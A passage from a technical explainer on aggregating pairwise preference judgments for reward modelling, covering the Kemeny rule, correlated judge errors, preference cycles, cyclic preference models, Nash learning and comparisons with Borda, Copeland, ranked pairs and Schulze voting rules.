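Extra votes remove errors only if the errors differ from vote to vote. Suppose that each judge prefers a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one 60 percent of the time. A single vote is then right 40 percent of the time, but the majority of a thousand independent votes is almost certain to be wrong. More data therefore makes the Kemeny ranking more likely to put the wrong answer first. An average accuracy well above 1/2 over all pairs can hide this problem, because the majority on this pair depends on the judges' accuracy on this pair.

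Judges who are each right more often than not can also make the same mistakes. If nine independent judges are each right with probability 0.7 and all prefer A to B, the odds that A is better are about 2,050 to 1. If eight of them copied the ninth, the odds are only 7 to 3, even though the votes are identical. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call the usual assumption of independence unrealistic when social ties connect the voters. Annotators who never meet may still make the same mistakes because they follow the same written guidelines.

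The problem is especially serious for repeated queries to one generative reward model. Asking the same model eight times averages out the randomness in its verdicts, but any preference for length or a confident tone affects all eight. These verdicts are weaker evidence than eight from judges with different weaknesses, yet the likelihood formula treats both sets the same. A developer could detect some of the shared error by swapping the order of the two responses in the prompt, or by comparing the verdicts with known answers.

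Braverman and Mossel note that their results hold without independence if every comparison has at least probability p of being right, whatever the outcomes of the others, with p above 1/2. The copying judges violate this condition because once the ninth judge makes a mistake, the other eight are certain to repeat it.

A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about chance. If the annotators' rankings are at an average distance of t from the true order, the Kemeny ranking is at most 2t away from it. The Kemeny ranking is at least as close to the annotators' rankings, on average, as the true order is, so its average distance from them is also at most t. By the triangle inequality, its distance from the true order is at most the sum of the two averages. If annotators who rank eight responses get 4 of the 28 pairs wrong on average, the Kemeny ranking gets at most 8 wrong. Procaccia, Shah and Zick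 develop this worst-case approach, in which an adversary rather than chance produces the errors, in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*. They report that it gave significantly more accurate rankings on real data than the alternatives they tried.

### How many judgments are enough

A Kemeny ranking never contradicts the majority on two responses that it places next to each other. If it did, swapping the two would increase its agreement with the pairwise preferences, because no other pair would change order. For the true order to be the only Kemeny ranking, the majority must therefore be right about every pair of adjacent responses in the true order.

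The Kemeny rule can single out the true order only if the majority is right on every pair of neighbors in that order, so a small number of votes limits how often it succeeds. Suppose a judge compares every pair of eight responses eight times, the numbers Wang and colleagues use, and each verdict is independent and right 70 percent of the time. The majority on a given pair is right with probability 0.81, wrong with probability 0.06, and otherwise tied. The chance of a correct majority on all seven neighboring pairs is only 22 percent, so the rule singles out the true order at most that often. If each verdict is right 90 percent of the time, the limit rises to 97 percent.

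Most of the errors are small, however. Braverman and Mossel's main result assumes that a judge compares each pair of n items once, and that each comparison is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ for some fixed γ above zero. They don't expect this to recover the exact order, since the only direct evidence about two neighboring items is one noisy comparison. But they prove that, with high probability, every Kemeny ranking is close to the true order. The sum of the items' distances from their true positions grows only in proportion to n, and the largest such distance grows only in proportion to log n.

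The proof begins with a wrong order that differs from the true one on d pairs. This order can agree with the comparisons as well as the true order does, or better, only if at least half of those d comparisons went wrong. The probability of this is at most exp(−2dγ²), which at γ = 0.2 is 0.92 for a single pair but 0.0003 for a hundred pairs. There are enormously many orders far from the truth, but each is so unlikely to match or beat the true order that it is still unlikely that any of them does. The theorem concerns long lists and gives no useful bound for eight responses, because one constant in the proof is 70/γ², or 1,750 at γ = 0.2.

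Complete rankings contain more information. Caragiannis and colleagues consider m options and independent rankings from the Mallows model. They prove that the Kemeny rule returns the exact true order with probability at least 1 − ε given a number of rankings proportional to log(m/ε), and that no rule can do this with a number that grows more slowly. To prove that the Kemeny rule succeeds, they bound the chance that any majority is wrong. Applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that at p = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, 80 rankings are enough for eight responses and 98 are enough for sixteen. The bound is conservative, so fewer rankings would probably be enough.

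The same guarantee covers every rule that follows the majorities when they form a consistent order, including ranked pairs and Copeland's method. With random tie-breaking, no rule needs fewer rankings from the Mallows model than the Kemeny rule to reach a given accuracy. Plurality, which counts only first places, needs a number of rankings that grows exponentially with m. At p = 0.7, the worst of eight responses comes first in only about one ranking in 660, so plurality has almost no evidence for ordering the bottom of the list. For the Borda rule, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number of rankings proportional to m² log(m/ε) is enough.

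All these figures assume that somebody has judged every pair. If a pair of neighbors in the true order has no votes, swapping the two leaves the agreement unchanged, so the Kemeny rule cannot identify the true order however many votes the other pairs receive. For example, the 32 models in the Chatbot Arena votes form 31 neighboring pairs. Such sparse data could include all 31 only by great luck, or if the people who chose the pairs already had a good idea of the order.

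*Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings* (Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos, 2020) extends the Mallows model to annotators who each rank only some of the options. Its guarantees for recovering the complete order require every pair of options to appear together often enough. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) analyzes a fast sorting algorithm for separate comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, though the algorithm does not compute a Kemeny ranking. If every comparison has the same accuracy, the number of pairs it misorders is at most about n³/N for n options and N comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

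## Cycles that may not be errors

The argument for treating the Kemeny ranking as an estimate assumes that the responses have one true order, which would mean that every cycle contains at least one mistake. But cycles can form when nobody has made a mistake, and whether a developer should remove a cycle depends on what caused it.

### Where cycles come from

The simplest source of cycles is random error. A judge who usually prefers A to C might pick C once through inattention or, if the judge is a language model, through the random sampling of its words. If the judge also preferred A to B and B to C, that choice creates a cycle.

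Cycles can also come from people who are each consistent but want different things, as in Condorcet's example. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with three equal groups of people instead of three annotators. Each majority in the cycle is two thirds of the population, and polling more people will not remove the cycle.

Finally, a single judge can produce a stable cycle by paying attention to different qualities in different pairs. Suppose three responses have these ratings:

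| | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A judge who decides each pair by the quality on which the two responses differ most will prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for warmth. Each verdict has a sensible reason, and the judge would give the same verdicts if asked again. The ratings of each response add up to 6, so a judge who added them would rank all three equally.

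### The rate that noise alone produces

Suppose that the true order is A, B, C and that a judge compares each pair once. Each verdict is right with probability p, independently of the others. The three verdicts can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles:

- A over B, B over C and C over A. Two verdicts are right and one is wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p).
- B over A, C over B and A over C. One verdict is right and two are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)².

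The sum is p(1 − p) × (p + 1 − p), which simplifies to p(1 − p). A cycle therefore appears with probability 0.24 if p = 0.6, 0.21 if p = 0.7 and 0.09 if p = 0.9. The highest possible rate is 0.25, when the judge guesses. Since even guessing gives a consistent order three times out of four, the absence of a cycle among three responses is weak evidence about the judge.

The formula overstates the rate of cycles if some pairs are easier than others. A single mistake creates a cycle only if it is about A and C, the best and worst responses, because a mistake about two neighbors produces a different consistent order. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 1 between neighbors, the judge is right 73 percent of the time on neighbors and 88 percent of the time on A and C, and produces a cycle 13 percent of the time. A judge with the same average accuracy who was equally accurate on every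 pair would produce one 17 percent of the time.

Cycles become more common with more responses. Four responses give six comparisons. If q = p(1 − p), the probabilities of the 24 outcomes that form a consistent order add up to (1 − q)(1 − 2q), so the probability of at least one cycle is 3q − 2q². This is 0.60 if p = 0.6 and 0.25 if p = 0.9.

### What repeated judgments reveal

Repeated judgments help to tell the sources apart:

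| Source of the cycle | The same judge sees a pair again | Each judge's own majorities | Many more votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The verdict varies | A consistent order | The cycle fades |
| Disagreement | The verdict stays the same | A consistent order | The cycle remains |
| Shifting criteria | The verdict stays the same | A cycle | The cycle remains |

Random cycles become rarer as each pair gets more judgments, and the same formula gives their probability when p is replaced by the probability that the majority is right. For three responses and p = 0.7, a cycle appears 21 percent of the time with one judgment per pair, 9 percent with nine and less than 2 percent with 25.

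The size of the majorities also helps show whether a cycle is due to noise. In the nine-vote example, C beat A by only 5 to 4. Even if the judges would choose A 60 percent of the time, C would win a vote of nine 27 percent of the time, so noise could easily explain the cycle. Noise could not plausibly explain a cycle in which every vote was 9 to 0. At least one of those unanimous votes would have to be wrong, and judges who are right more than half the time make a unanimous mistake on a given pair less than one time in 512.

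If the judge is a language model with random sampling switched off, repeating a comparison produces the same verdict and reveals nothing. A stable cycle can also be an artifact of the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) that models which read both responses together often give different results when the order is swapped. A judge that favors whichever response comes first will produce a stable cycle if the program always lists A before B, B before C, and C before A. Asking about each pair in both orders would expose this bias.

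A judge trained on human preferences may also learn a cycle from disagreement among the people who supplied them. If those people formed three equal groups like Condorcet's annotators, the model may learn to choose each winner in the cycle about two thirds of the time. Repeated queries would show that the cycle persists, but not whether it comes from that disagreement or from the model's own shifting criteria.

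Many datasets do not allow any of these checks. Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one person labels each pair, because a second label would double the cost. With one vote per pair, a cycle of three labels looks the same whether it comes from a careless annotator, an annotator with shifting criteria, or three people who disagree.

### Measured rates for model judges

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the cycle incidence rate as the share of prompts for which a judge's verdicts contain at least one cycle. They measured it on RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, using prompts with four responses each. Language models judged all six pairs of responses for each prompt and could declare a tie, which adds no arrow to the graph. The rate ranged from 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

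The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the cycle rate. Qwen3-32B's rate ranged from 2.3 to 6.7 percent across four sets of instructions. Instructions to declare a tie whenever there was any doubt gave the lowest cycle rate but also the lowest accuracy, 76.8 percent, while the instructions with the highest cycle rate gave the highest accuracy, 85.7 percent. A judge can avoid cycles by declaring ties, so a low cycle rate does not by itself indicate a good judge.

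These figures do not fit the simple noise model. If Qwen3-32B were independently wrong on 14.3 percent of all comparisons, about 34 percent of prompts would have a cycle, five times the rate that Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed. Ties remove some cycles, but they made up only about 8 percent of comparisons on average. Qwen3-32B may instead make consistent mistakes, such as always preferring the longer response, or its random mistakes may mostly concern responses of similar quality. The accuracy figure covers only pairs that include the one correct response, so it can't show which explanation is right. In either case, many of the judge's mistakes leave no cycle for the Kemeny rule to remove.

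*Voting with the Graph* attributes cycles mainly to random error, but its noise model assumes this, and the paper concedes that responses with different strengths can produce genuine cycles. In a simulation used to support the paper's method, 85 percent of the arrows the method removed were mistakes, compared with 20 percent of all arrows. However, the simulated judges had a true order and made independent mistakes, so only mistakes could cause cycles. The paper also reports a training experiment in which reversing a random arrow in each cycle gave a slightly worse language model than deleting one, and takes this as evidence that cycles reflect uncertainty rather than firm but mistaken beliefs. The two models won 51.0 and 51.6 percent of comparisons on a standard benchmark, with standard deviations of about 1 point, so the difference is too small to support the claim. Asking the judges the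 same questions again would test it more directly.

### Cycles among human annotators

The case for cycles in human preferences relies on experiments in psychology. Zhang and colleagues and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both cite Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that people can have intransitive preferences. His experiments included choices between gambles, which are quite different from choices between two written answers.

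Both papers test their models on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated several responses to each prompt on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. To build a cycle, the researchers choose three responses and label each pair by a different quality, much as the judge with shifting criteria does. No person expressed these preferences, so the tests show whether a model can learn a cycle but don't measure how often annotators produce one.

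Xiao and colleagues say that cycles are likely, but they base this on the theorem by Liu, Long and colleagues about randomly chosen rankings, not on a measured rate of cycles.

How annotators give their judgments also matters. Xiao and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that a labeler ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. They argue that cycles could arise in such data because they know of no requirement that labelers give a strict order. However, if one labeler ranked the whole list, the comparisons derived from that ranking could not contain a cycle. Measuring how often human judgments form cycles requires at least three responses per prompt and separate judgments of every pair. Finding the source of the cycles also requires several judgments per pair and a record of who made each one.

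### What a forced order loses

If a cycle is genuine, any ranking misrepresents it. In Condorcet's example, the ranking A, B, C puts C last even though two thirds of the annotators prefer C to A. A language model trained on this ranking learns to treat C as the worst response, although C loses only to B. Halpern and colleagues object more generally that combining conflicting judgments into one score settles trade-offs between values without showing how.

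Developers have a practical reason to force an order, because algorithms such as GRPO need a number for each response, and any set of numbers puts the responses in order, possibly with ties. But the numbers don't have to come from the Kemeny rule. A developer could instead use the share of comparisons that each response wins, which is the same for all three responses in Condorcet's cycle. A developer who believes that the cycle is genuine may prefer this tie to an arbitrary choice among three rankings.

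The amount of information the ranking discards also varies. In the nine-vote example, breaking the cycle overrules a majority with a margin of one vote. When the overruled margins are this small, treating the cycle as noise loses little information. If every majority in the cycle were 9 to 0, the ranking would contradict nine judgments that all agree.

### Preference models that represent cycles

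Another approach is to keep the cycle in the preference model. The General Preference Model, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, gives each response a vector, a list of numbers, instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, the vectors are arrows in a plane, and the log-odds that a judge prefers i to j are

s(i, j) = L_i × L_j × sin(θ_j − θ_i),

where L is the length of an arrow and θ is its angle. If three arrows of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next with probability 0.70, which forms a cycle. Swapping i and j only changes the sign of the result, so the order of the two responses makes no difference. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which one of the two numbers is the same for every response. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough numbers per response, the vectors can reproduce any table of log-odds.

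The method takes little compute. To compare eight responses, a model that takes two responses at a time must process 28 pairs, or 56 if it processes each pair in both orders. The General Preference Model processes each of the eight responses once, then does a small amount of arithmetic for each pair.

Zhang and colleagues' model predicted 100 percent of the preferences in the artificial cycles correctly, while Bradley-Terry models, which cannot represent a cycle, scored between 50.0 and 62.9 percent. However, the researchers tested the models on the same dataset they had trained them on, using different comparison pairs. The perfect score therefore shows that their model can represent cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

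A two-number version cannot represent a cycle together with a fourth response that beats all three members. For the three to form a cycle, their arrows must point in directions all around the circle, but a response can only beat others whose arrows lie within the same half of it. Huang and colleagues solve this by giving each response both a score r and a vector v. The log-odds are then

(r_i − r_j) + a cyclic term that depends on v_i and v_j.

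The cyclic term is bounded, so a response with a high enough score beats every member of the cycle.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that a cyclic term does not always produce a cycle. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the log-odds are 0.41 for each pair. Scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27 for A, B and C give log-odds of 0.27 for A over B and B over C, and 0.54 for A over C. The cyclic term makes up the difference by adding 0.14 to each of the first two and subtracting 0.14 from the third. The majorities still give the order A, B, C, which is also the Kemeny ranking.

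On ordinary preference data, the benefits of these models are less clear. Zhang and colleagues report that the best version of their model scored 82.3 percent on RewardBench, against 74.9 percent for Bradley-Terry with the same small base model, and 91.9 against 90.6 percent with a larger one. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2:

| Preference model | Small base model (Gemma-2B) | Larger base model (Llama-3.1-8B) |
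|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus vector, best version | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Differences of about a point are hard to interpret. In one test with the larger model, removing a constraint that the theory requires raised the combined model's average from 70.7 to 71.2 percent. Most of the benchmark also involves picking the one correct response out of four, which a single score per response can do. A higher result is therefore not evidence that the training data contained genuine cycles.

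After three rounds of training with Zhang and colleagues' preference model, a language model won more comparisons than one trained with Bradley-Terry in all four settings, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. Its answers were also longer, and AI judges often favor longer answers. After a correction for length, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Huang and colleagues report better results for the combined model. They used a training method that emphasizes the scores early and brings in the cyclic term later, and their language model won 46.8 percent of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, against 40.9 percent for Bradley-Terry. The judges in these tests were also GPT models.

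### Returning a mixture of responses

A preference model that contains a cycle does not determine which response the language model should give. One solution from voting theory is a maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that no single response beats, on average, a response drawn from the lottery. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, that response is called a Condorcet winner, and the lottery always returns it. In Condorcet's cycle, each response has a probability of one third.

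The result can differ sharply from the Kemeny ranking. In the nine-vote example, the lottery returns A with probability 3/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 5/9. A doesn't beat this mixture, because it has a margin of 5 over B and −1 over C, which gives an average margin of 5 × 1/9 − 1 × 5/9 = 0. The averages for B and C are also zero. The most likely response is C, which the Kemeny ranking puts last. C is the only response that beats A, and its loss to B matters little because B loses to A by so much that the lottery rarely returns B.

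Nash learning applies the same idea to a language model, which already assigns probabilities to responses. Huang and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues with introducing it. With π again standing for a policy, the aim is to find

the π that maximizes the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

Two policies play a game in which each tries to produce responses that the preference model will choose over the other's. At the solution, called a Nash equilibrium, no rival policy can win more than half the time. If every pair of responses has the same number of votes, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery over the responses.

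In practice, a policy can train against itself. In each round it generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each response y beats the others, and the policy changes according to

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(η × win rate of y),

where η sets the size of the step. Huang and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The latest policy need not do so, because in a cycle each round may favor whatever beats the previous round's favorite. Their experiments evaluated the policies from individual rounds, up to the third, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover them.

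Halpern and colleagues say that Nash learning achieves optimal guarantees for welfare, the overall value of the responses to the people whose preferences it uses. Its main drawback is that it needs pairwise comparisons throughout training, which takes a lot of computation unless the preference model uses vectors. It also gives different users different answers to the same question. That may be ideal when three styles of poem each appeal to a third of readers, but if the cycle comes from noisy judgments about a factual question, Nash learning will give some users a wrong answer.

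### When 51 percent agree

Even without cycles, the Kemeny rule can override a large minority, as when five annotators outvoted four who held the reverse ranking. If 51 of 100 annotators submit the same ranking, the rule returns that ranking, and the other 49 have no influence. They have no influence on a maximal lottery either, because the response at the top of the shared ranking is a Condorcet winner, which the lottery always selects. Following the majority may be reasonable when annotators are estimating a fact, but when they want different things from an answer, the result reflects only the majority's preferences.

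*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) studies an alternative to the Kemeny rule that gives minorities more influence. It minimizes the sum of the squared Kendall tau distances to the annotators' rankings. Because of the squaring, one large distance adds more to the sum than several small ones with the same total, so the rule avoids rankings that are very far from any one annotator's.

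With two groups, the result is roughly proportional to their sizes. Let a share α of the annotators hold one ranking and the rest hold another, with D pairs in the opposite order. A compromise that differs from the first group's ranking on a pairs differs from the other on at least D − a, so the quantity to minimize is

α × a² + (1 − α) × (D − a)².

This is smallest when a = (1 − α)D. The combined ranking therefore agrees with a group that has 75 percent of the annotators on about 75 percent of the disputed pairs. If 51 percent rank eight responses in one order and 49 percent in the opposite order, D is 28 and the best whole number for a is 14, so the ranking agrees with each group on half of the pairs. Lederer and colleagues also prove limits on how far the result can be from any group's ranking, depending on the group's size.

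The squared rule leaves more ties in such cases. With eight responses, 3,836 rankings agree with each of the two opposed groups on exactly 14 pairs, and the rule scores them all equally. It determines how many pairs each group wins but not which ones, although people may care much more about the top of the list than the bottom.

The squared rule also needs more data than the Kemeny rule, because a table of vote counts does not contain enough information. Two annotators who rank A, B, C and C, B, A produce one vote in each direction on every pair, and so do two who rank B, A, C and C, A, B. The squared rule accepts A, B, C as a compromise for the second two annotators, where its distances from their rankings are 1 and 2, but not for the first two, where the distances are 0 and 3. A developer using the rule must therefore keep each annotator's full ranking, which separate comparisons by different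 people do not provide.

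## The Kemeny rule compared with Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze

Kemeny proposed both the rule now named after him and its squared version, and left open which was better. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, argue for the Kemeny rule because it always gives first place to an option that beats every other by a majority, which the squared rule may not do. They start from axioms, general conditions that a good voting rule should satisfy, and don't assume that the options have a true order. Judged by axioms, the Kemeny rule has several serious rivals, and four of them also need only the table of votes.

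### The four rival rules

Jean-Charles de Borda presented his rule to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770. It ranks responses by total points. An annotator's last choice gets 0 points, the next-to-last gets 1, and so on up the list. A response therefore gets one point for each response ranked below it, so its total, called its Borda score, is the number of pairwise votes it receives. The same count works when annotators compare pairs separately instead of ranking a full list. If some pairs have more judgments than others, raw totals favor the responses that annotators saw most often, so vote shares are a better measure. When every pair has the same number of judgments, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order as Borda.

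Copeland's rule counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority of any size. Ties are common because there are few possible scores.

Ranked pairs builds a ranking one pair at a time:

1. List the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Take the first one and fix its winner above its loser.
3. Go down the list and do the same with each majority, but skip any that would close a cycle with those already fixed.
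4. Read off the ranking once every pair has had its turn.

Markus Schulze developed his method in 1997, and organizations such as Debian, a free software project, use it in their elections. It compares chains of majorities:

1. For every two responses i and j, find the chains that lead from i to j, in which each response beats the next by a majority.
2. Give each chain the strength of its weakest link.
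3. Place i above j if the strongest chain from i to j is stronger than the strongest chain from j to i.

### One table, five results

Suppose there are four responses and eleven independent judgments on each pair. Each row shows how many judgments prefer that response to the one at the head of the column:

| | X | Y | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| **Y** | 1 | – | 9 | 9 |
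| **P** | 8 | 2 | – | 6 |
| **Q** | 8 | 2 | 5 | – |

X beats Y by 10 to 1, Y beats both P and Q by 9 to 2, and P and Q each beat X by 8 to 3. P beats Q by only 6 to 5. Eleven complete rankings could not have produced these counts. The majorities for X over Y, Y over P and P over X total 27 votes, but eleven rankings can contribute at most 22 votes to a cycle of three. The votes must come from separate comparisons, such as repeated queries to a generative reward model.

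The five rules give five different results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Kemeny | Y, P, Q, X |
| Ranked pairs | X, Y, P, Q |
| Schulze | X, Y, then P and Q tied |
| Borda | Y, then X and P tied, then Q |
| Copeland | Y and P tied, then X and Q tied |

The Kemeny ranking agrees with 9 + 9 + 1 + 6 + 8 + 8 = 41 of the 66 judgments.

Ranked pairs first fixes X above Y, which has a margin of 9, then Y above P and Y above Q, which each have a margin of 7. Together these imply that X is above P and Q, so the rule skips the majorities for P and Q over X. Finally, it fixes P above Q. The resulting ranking agrees with 40 judgments, one fewer than the Kemeny ranking.

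Schulze's method ranks X above Y because the strongest chain from X to Y is the direct majority of 10 votes, while the strongest chains back run through P or Q, for example from Y to P to X, and have 8 votes at their weakest link. X and Y both rank above P and Q, because each has a chain of strength 9 to P and to Q, and the strongest chains back have strength 8. P and Q tie, although a 6–5 majority prefers P, because the strongest chain in each direction has strength 8, which is more than the direct majority. One chain runs from P through X and Y to Q, and the other runs from Q through X and Y to P.

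The Borda scores are the row totals, which are 19 for Y, 16 each for X and P, and 15 for Q. The Copeland scores are 2 each for Y and P, and 1 each for X and Q.

### One strong majority against two weaker ones

The Kemeny ranking puts Y first and X last, even though X won ten of its eleven comparisons with Y. This is the most lopsided majority in the table and the only one the ranking contradicts.

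Two ways of breaking all the cycles keep the total overruled margin low. One is to overrule X over Y, which has a margin of 9. The other, which ranked pairs uses, is to keep X over Y and overrule both P over X and Q over X, for a total of 5 + 5 = 10. The Kemeny rule minimizes this total, so it overrules the large majority. Ranked pairs considers that majority first, and no number of smaller ones can overturn it.

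Which result is more sensible depends on how P and Q are related. If they are quite different answers, two separate comparisons suggest X is poor. If Q is a paraphrase of P, the judges have in effect compared the same answer with X twice, and the Kemeny rule counts their preference twice.

The Kemeny result is also fragile here, because changing one judgment out of 66 would move X from last place to first. If the one dissenting judgment on X and Y changed, the majority for X would be 11 to 0 and the Kemeny ranking would become X, Y, P, Q, with an agreement of 41 against 40. The top response or responses under each of the other four rules would stay the same.

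### Properties that separate the rules

When all judges submit complete rankings, the five rules have these properties:

| Property | Kemeny | Borda | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response that beats all others comes first (Condorcet) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two groups with the same ranking keep it when merged (reinforcement) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
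| Removing the first or last response leaves the rest in order (local independence) | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Adding a near-copy of one response does not reorder the others (clone independence) | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Extra voters never replace the winner with a response they like less (participation) | no | yes | no | no | no |

All five also satisfy the Pareto condition: if every annotator prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B. For the Kemeny rule, suppose a ranking has B above A although every annotator prefers A. Swapping the two makes the ranking agree with every annotator on that pair. The swap can't reduce agreement on pairs involving a response C ranked between them, because anyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C, and anyone who prefers C to A also prefers C to B. Total agreement therefore increases, so the original ranking was not a Kemeny ranking.

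This proof assumes that each annotator has a consistent ranking. When pairs are judged separately, the Kemeny rule can overrule a unanimous vote. Suppose that X beat Y by 11 to 0 in the eleven-vote example, and that P and Q each beat X by 9 to 2. Overruling the unanimous vote would go against a margin of 11, while keeping it would go against margins totaling 14, so the Kemeny ranking would again be Y, P, Q, X. Ranked pairs would keep the unanimous vote, because only other unanimous votes could block it when every pair has the same number of judgments.

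### Following the majority

The Borda rule can fail the Condorcet condition. For example, three annotators rank A, B, C, and two rank B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B has the highest Borda score, with 7 against 6 for A and 2 for C. The squared Kemeny rule also puts B first, with the ranking B, A, C, while the Kemeny rule gives A, B, C.

Some people would prefer the Borda result because all five annotators rank B first or second, while two of them rank A last. The Condorcet condition does not depend on how far down the list A falls.

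A related condition, pairwise majority consistency, requires a rule to choose the ranking that matches every majority preference whenever one exists. When no pair ties, the Kemeny rule, Copeland's rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all satisfy this condition, so they give identical rankings unless the table contains a cycle.

### Merging groups of judges

Reinforcement means that if two separate groups of judges arrive at the same ranking, the merged group should too. If the groups have several tied rankings and share some of them, the merged result should be exactly the shared ones.

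The Kemeny rule satisfies this because agreement adds up. Merging two groups adds their vote counts, so for every ranking π,

Agree(π) in the merged group = Agree(π) in group 1 + Agree(π) in group 2.

If π has the highest agreement in both groups, no ranking can have a higher total agreement. Another ranking can equal that total only if it also has the highest agreement in both groups. Borda scores also add across groups, so the Borda rule satisfies reinforcement too.

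Ranked pairs does not. In the table below, the first group is the eleven-vote example and the second is another group that has judged the same four responses:

| Pair | Group 1 | Group 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 10–1 | 7–4 | 17–5 |
| Y against P | 9–2 | 10–1 | 19–3 |
| Y against Q | 9–2 | 3–8 | 12–10 |
| X against P | 3–8 | 10–1 | 13–9 |
| X against Q | 3–8 | 2–9 | 5–17 |
| P against Q | 6–5 | 10–1 | 16–6 |

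Ranked pairs gives X, Y, P, Q for each group but Q, X, Y, P for the merged votes, so Q moves from last to first. For the merged votes, it first fixes Y above P, then X above Y and Q above X. Within each group, larger majorities on other pairs had kept the method from placing Q above X. Those majorities were on different pairs in the two groups, but both groups had a majority for Q over X, so merging made that majority one of the largest.

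Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only rule with three properties. Their report appeared in 1977 and the journal version in 1978. The theorem considers rules that take complete rankings from any number of voters and return one or more rankings. The three conditions are:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, whatever their names.
- Reinforcement, which they call consistency.
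- A Condorcet condition on neighbors: if a majority prefers i to j, the result never has j immediately above i. If i and j tie and are next to each other, exchanging them gives another acceptable result.

The Kemeny rule satisfies the third condition because exchanging two neighbors affects no other pair. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other rule satisfies all three conditions. The first step is to show that any rule that satisfies them can depend only on the margins. Suppose groups G and H have the same margins. Let K be a third group whose votes cancel those margins, so that every pair ties in G and K together, and also in H and K together. By the condition on neighbors, every ranking is then acceptable to both combined groups. When all three groups are merged, reinforcement makes the result the same as G's, because H and K together accept every ranking. It also makes the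 result the same as H's, because G and K together accept every ranking. G and H must therefore have the same result.

This step rules out the squared Kemeny rule, which can give different results for groups with the same margins. The rest of the proof shows that any acceptable rule must add up the margins as Kemeny does. Young and Levenglick also tried a weaker Condorcet condition, which says only that an option that ties with every other can go anywhere in the ranking. This condition admits just two more rules, one that reverses the Kemeny ranking and one that declares all rankings tied.

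The theorem is a strong argument for the Kemeny rule only if reinforcement is important, and reinforcement has little practical effect when there are many responses. Reinforcement applies only if two groups return the same complete ranking, not if they agree only on the best response, and eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings.

When two groups' Kemeny rankings have the same winner but differ further down, merging the groups can change the winner. Suppose that in a group of ten annotators, four rank A, B, C, three rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B. The group's Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. In a second group of five, three rank A, C, B and two rank C, A, B, so its Kemeny ranking is A, C, B. Both groups put A first, but among all fifteen annotators, C beats both A and B by 8 to 7, so C wins.

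Young and Levenglick prove that no rule for picking winners can both follow the Condorcet condition, with ties between winners allowed, and guarantee that two groups with the same winner keep it when merged. Only scoring rules such as Borda and plurality, which award points for positions in each ranking, provide that guarantee. A developer who wants only the best response therefore has to give up one of the two properties, and choosing the Kemeny rule gives up the guarantee for merged groups.

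### Removing or adding responses

The Kemeny rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two responses to depend only on how judges compare those two. In the nine-vote example, the Kemeny ranking A, B, C puts A above C, although C beat A by 5 to 4. Without B, the same vote would put C above A.

When the responses are sampled from a language model, this means the outcome depends partly on chance. The model might generate A and C for the same prompt in two batches, with a different third response each time. Even if the judges give the same verdicts on A and C in both batches, the training signal could favor A in one and C in the other.

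Stanford's textbook chapter presents the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. With three or more options, such a rule can satisfy both the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it always follows a single voter.

The chapter gives a weaker condition that the Borda rule satisfies. It allows the choice between two options to depend both on which one each voter prefers and on how many options that voter places between them.

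The Kemeny rule satisfies local independence, which means that removing the response at the top or bottom of the ranking leaves the others in the same order. If the remaining responses had a better order, using it would also have improved the full ranking, because every pair that includes the removed response would keep its order. Repeating this argument shows that if a developer ranks eight responses and discards the bottom four, the top four are still in a Kemeny order. Removing a response from the middle can change the order of the others. In the eleven-vote example, the ranking is Y, P, Q, X, but removing P changes it to X, Y, Q.

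### Near-duplicates

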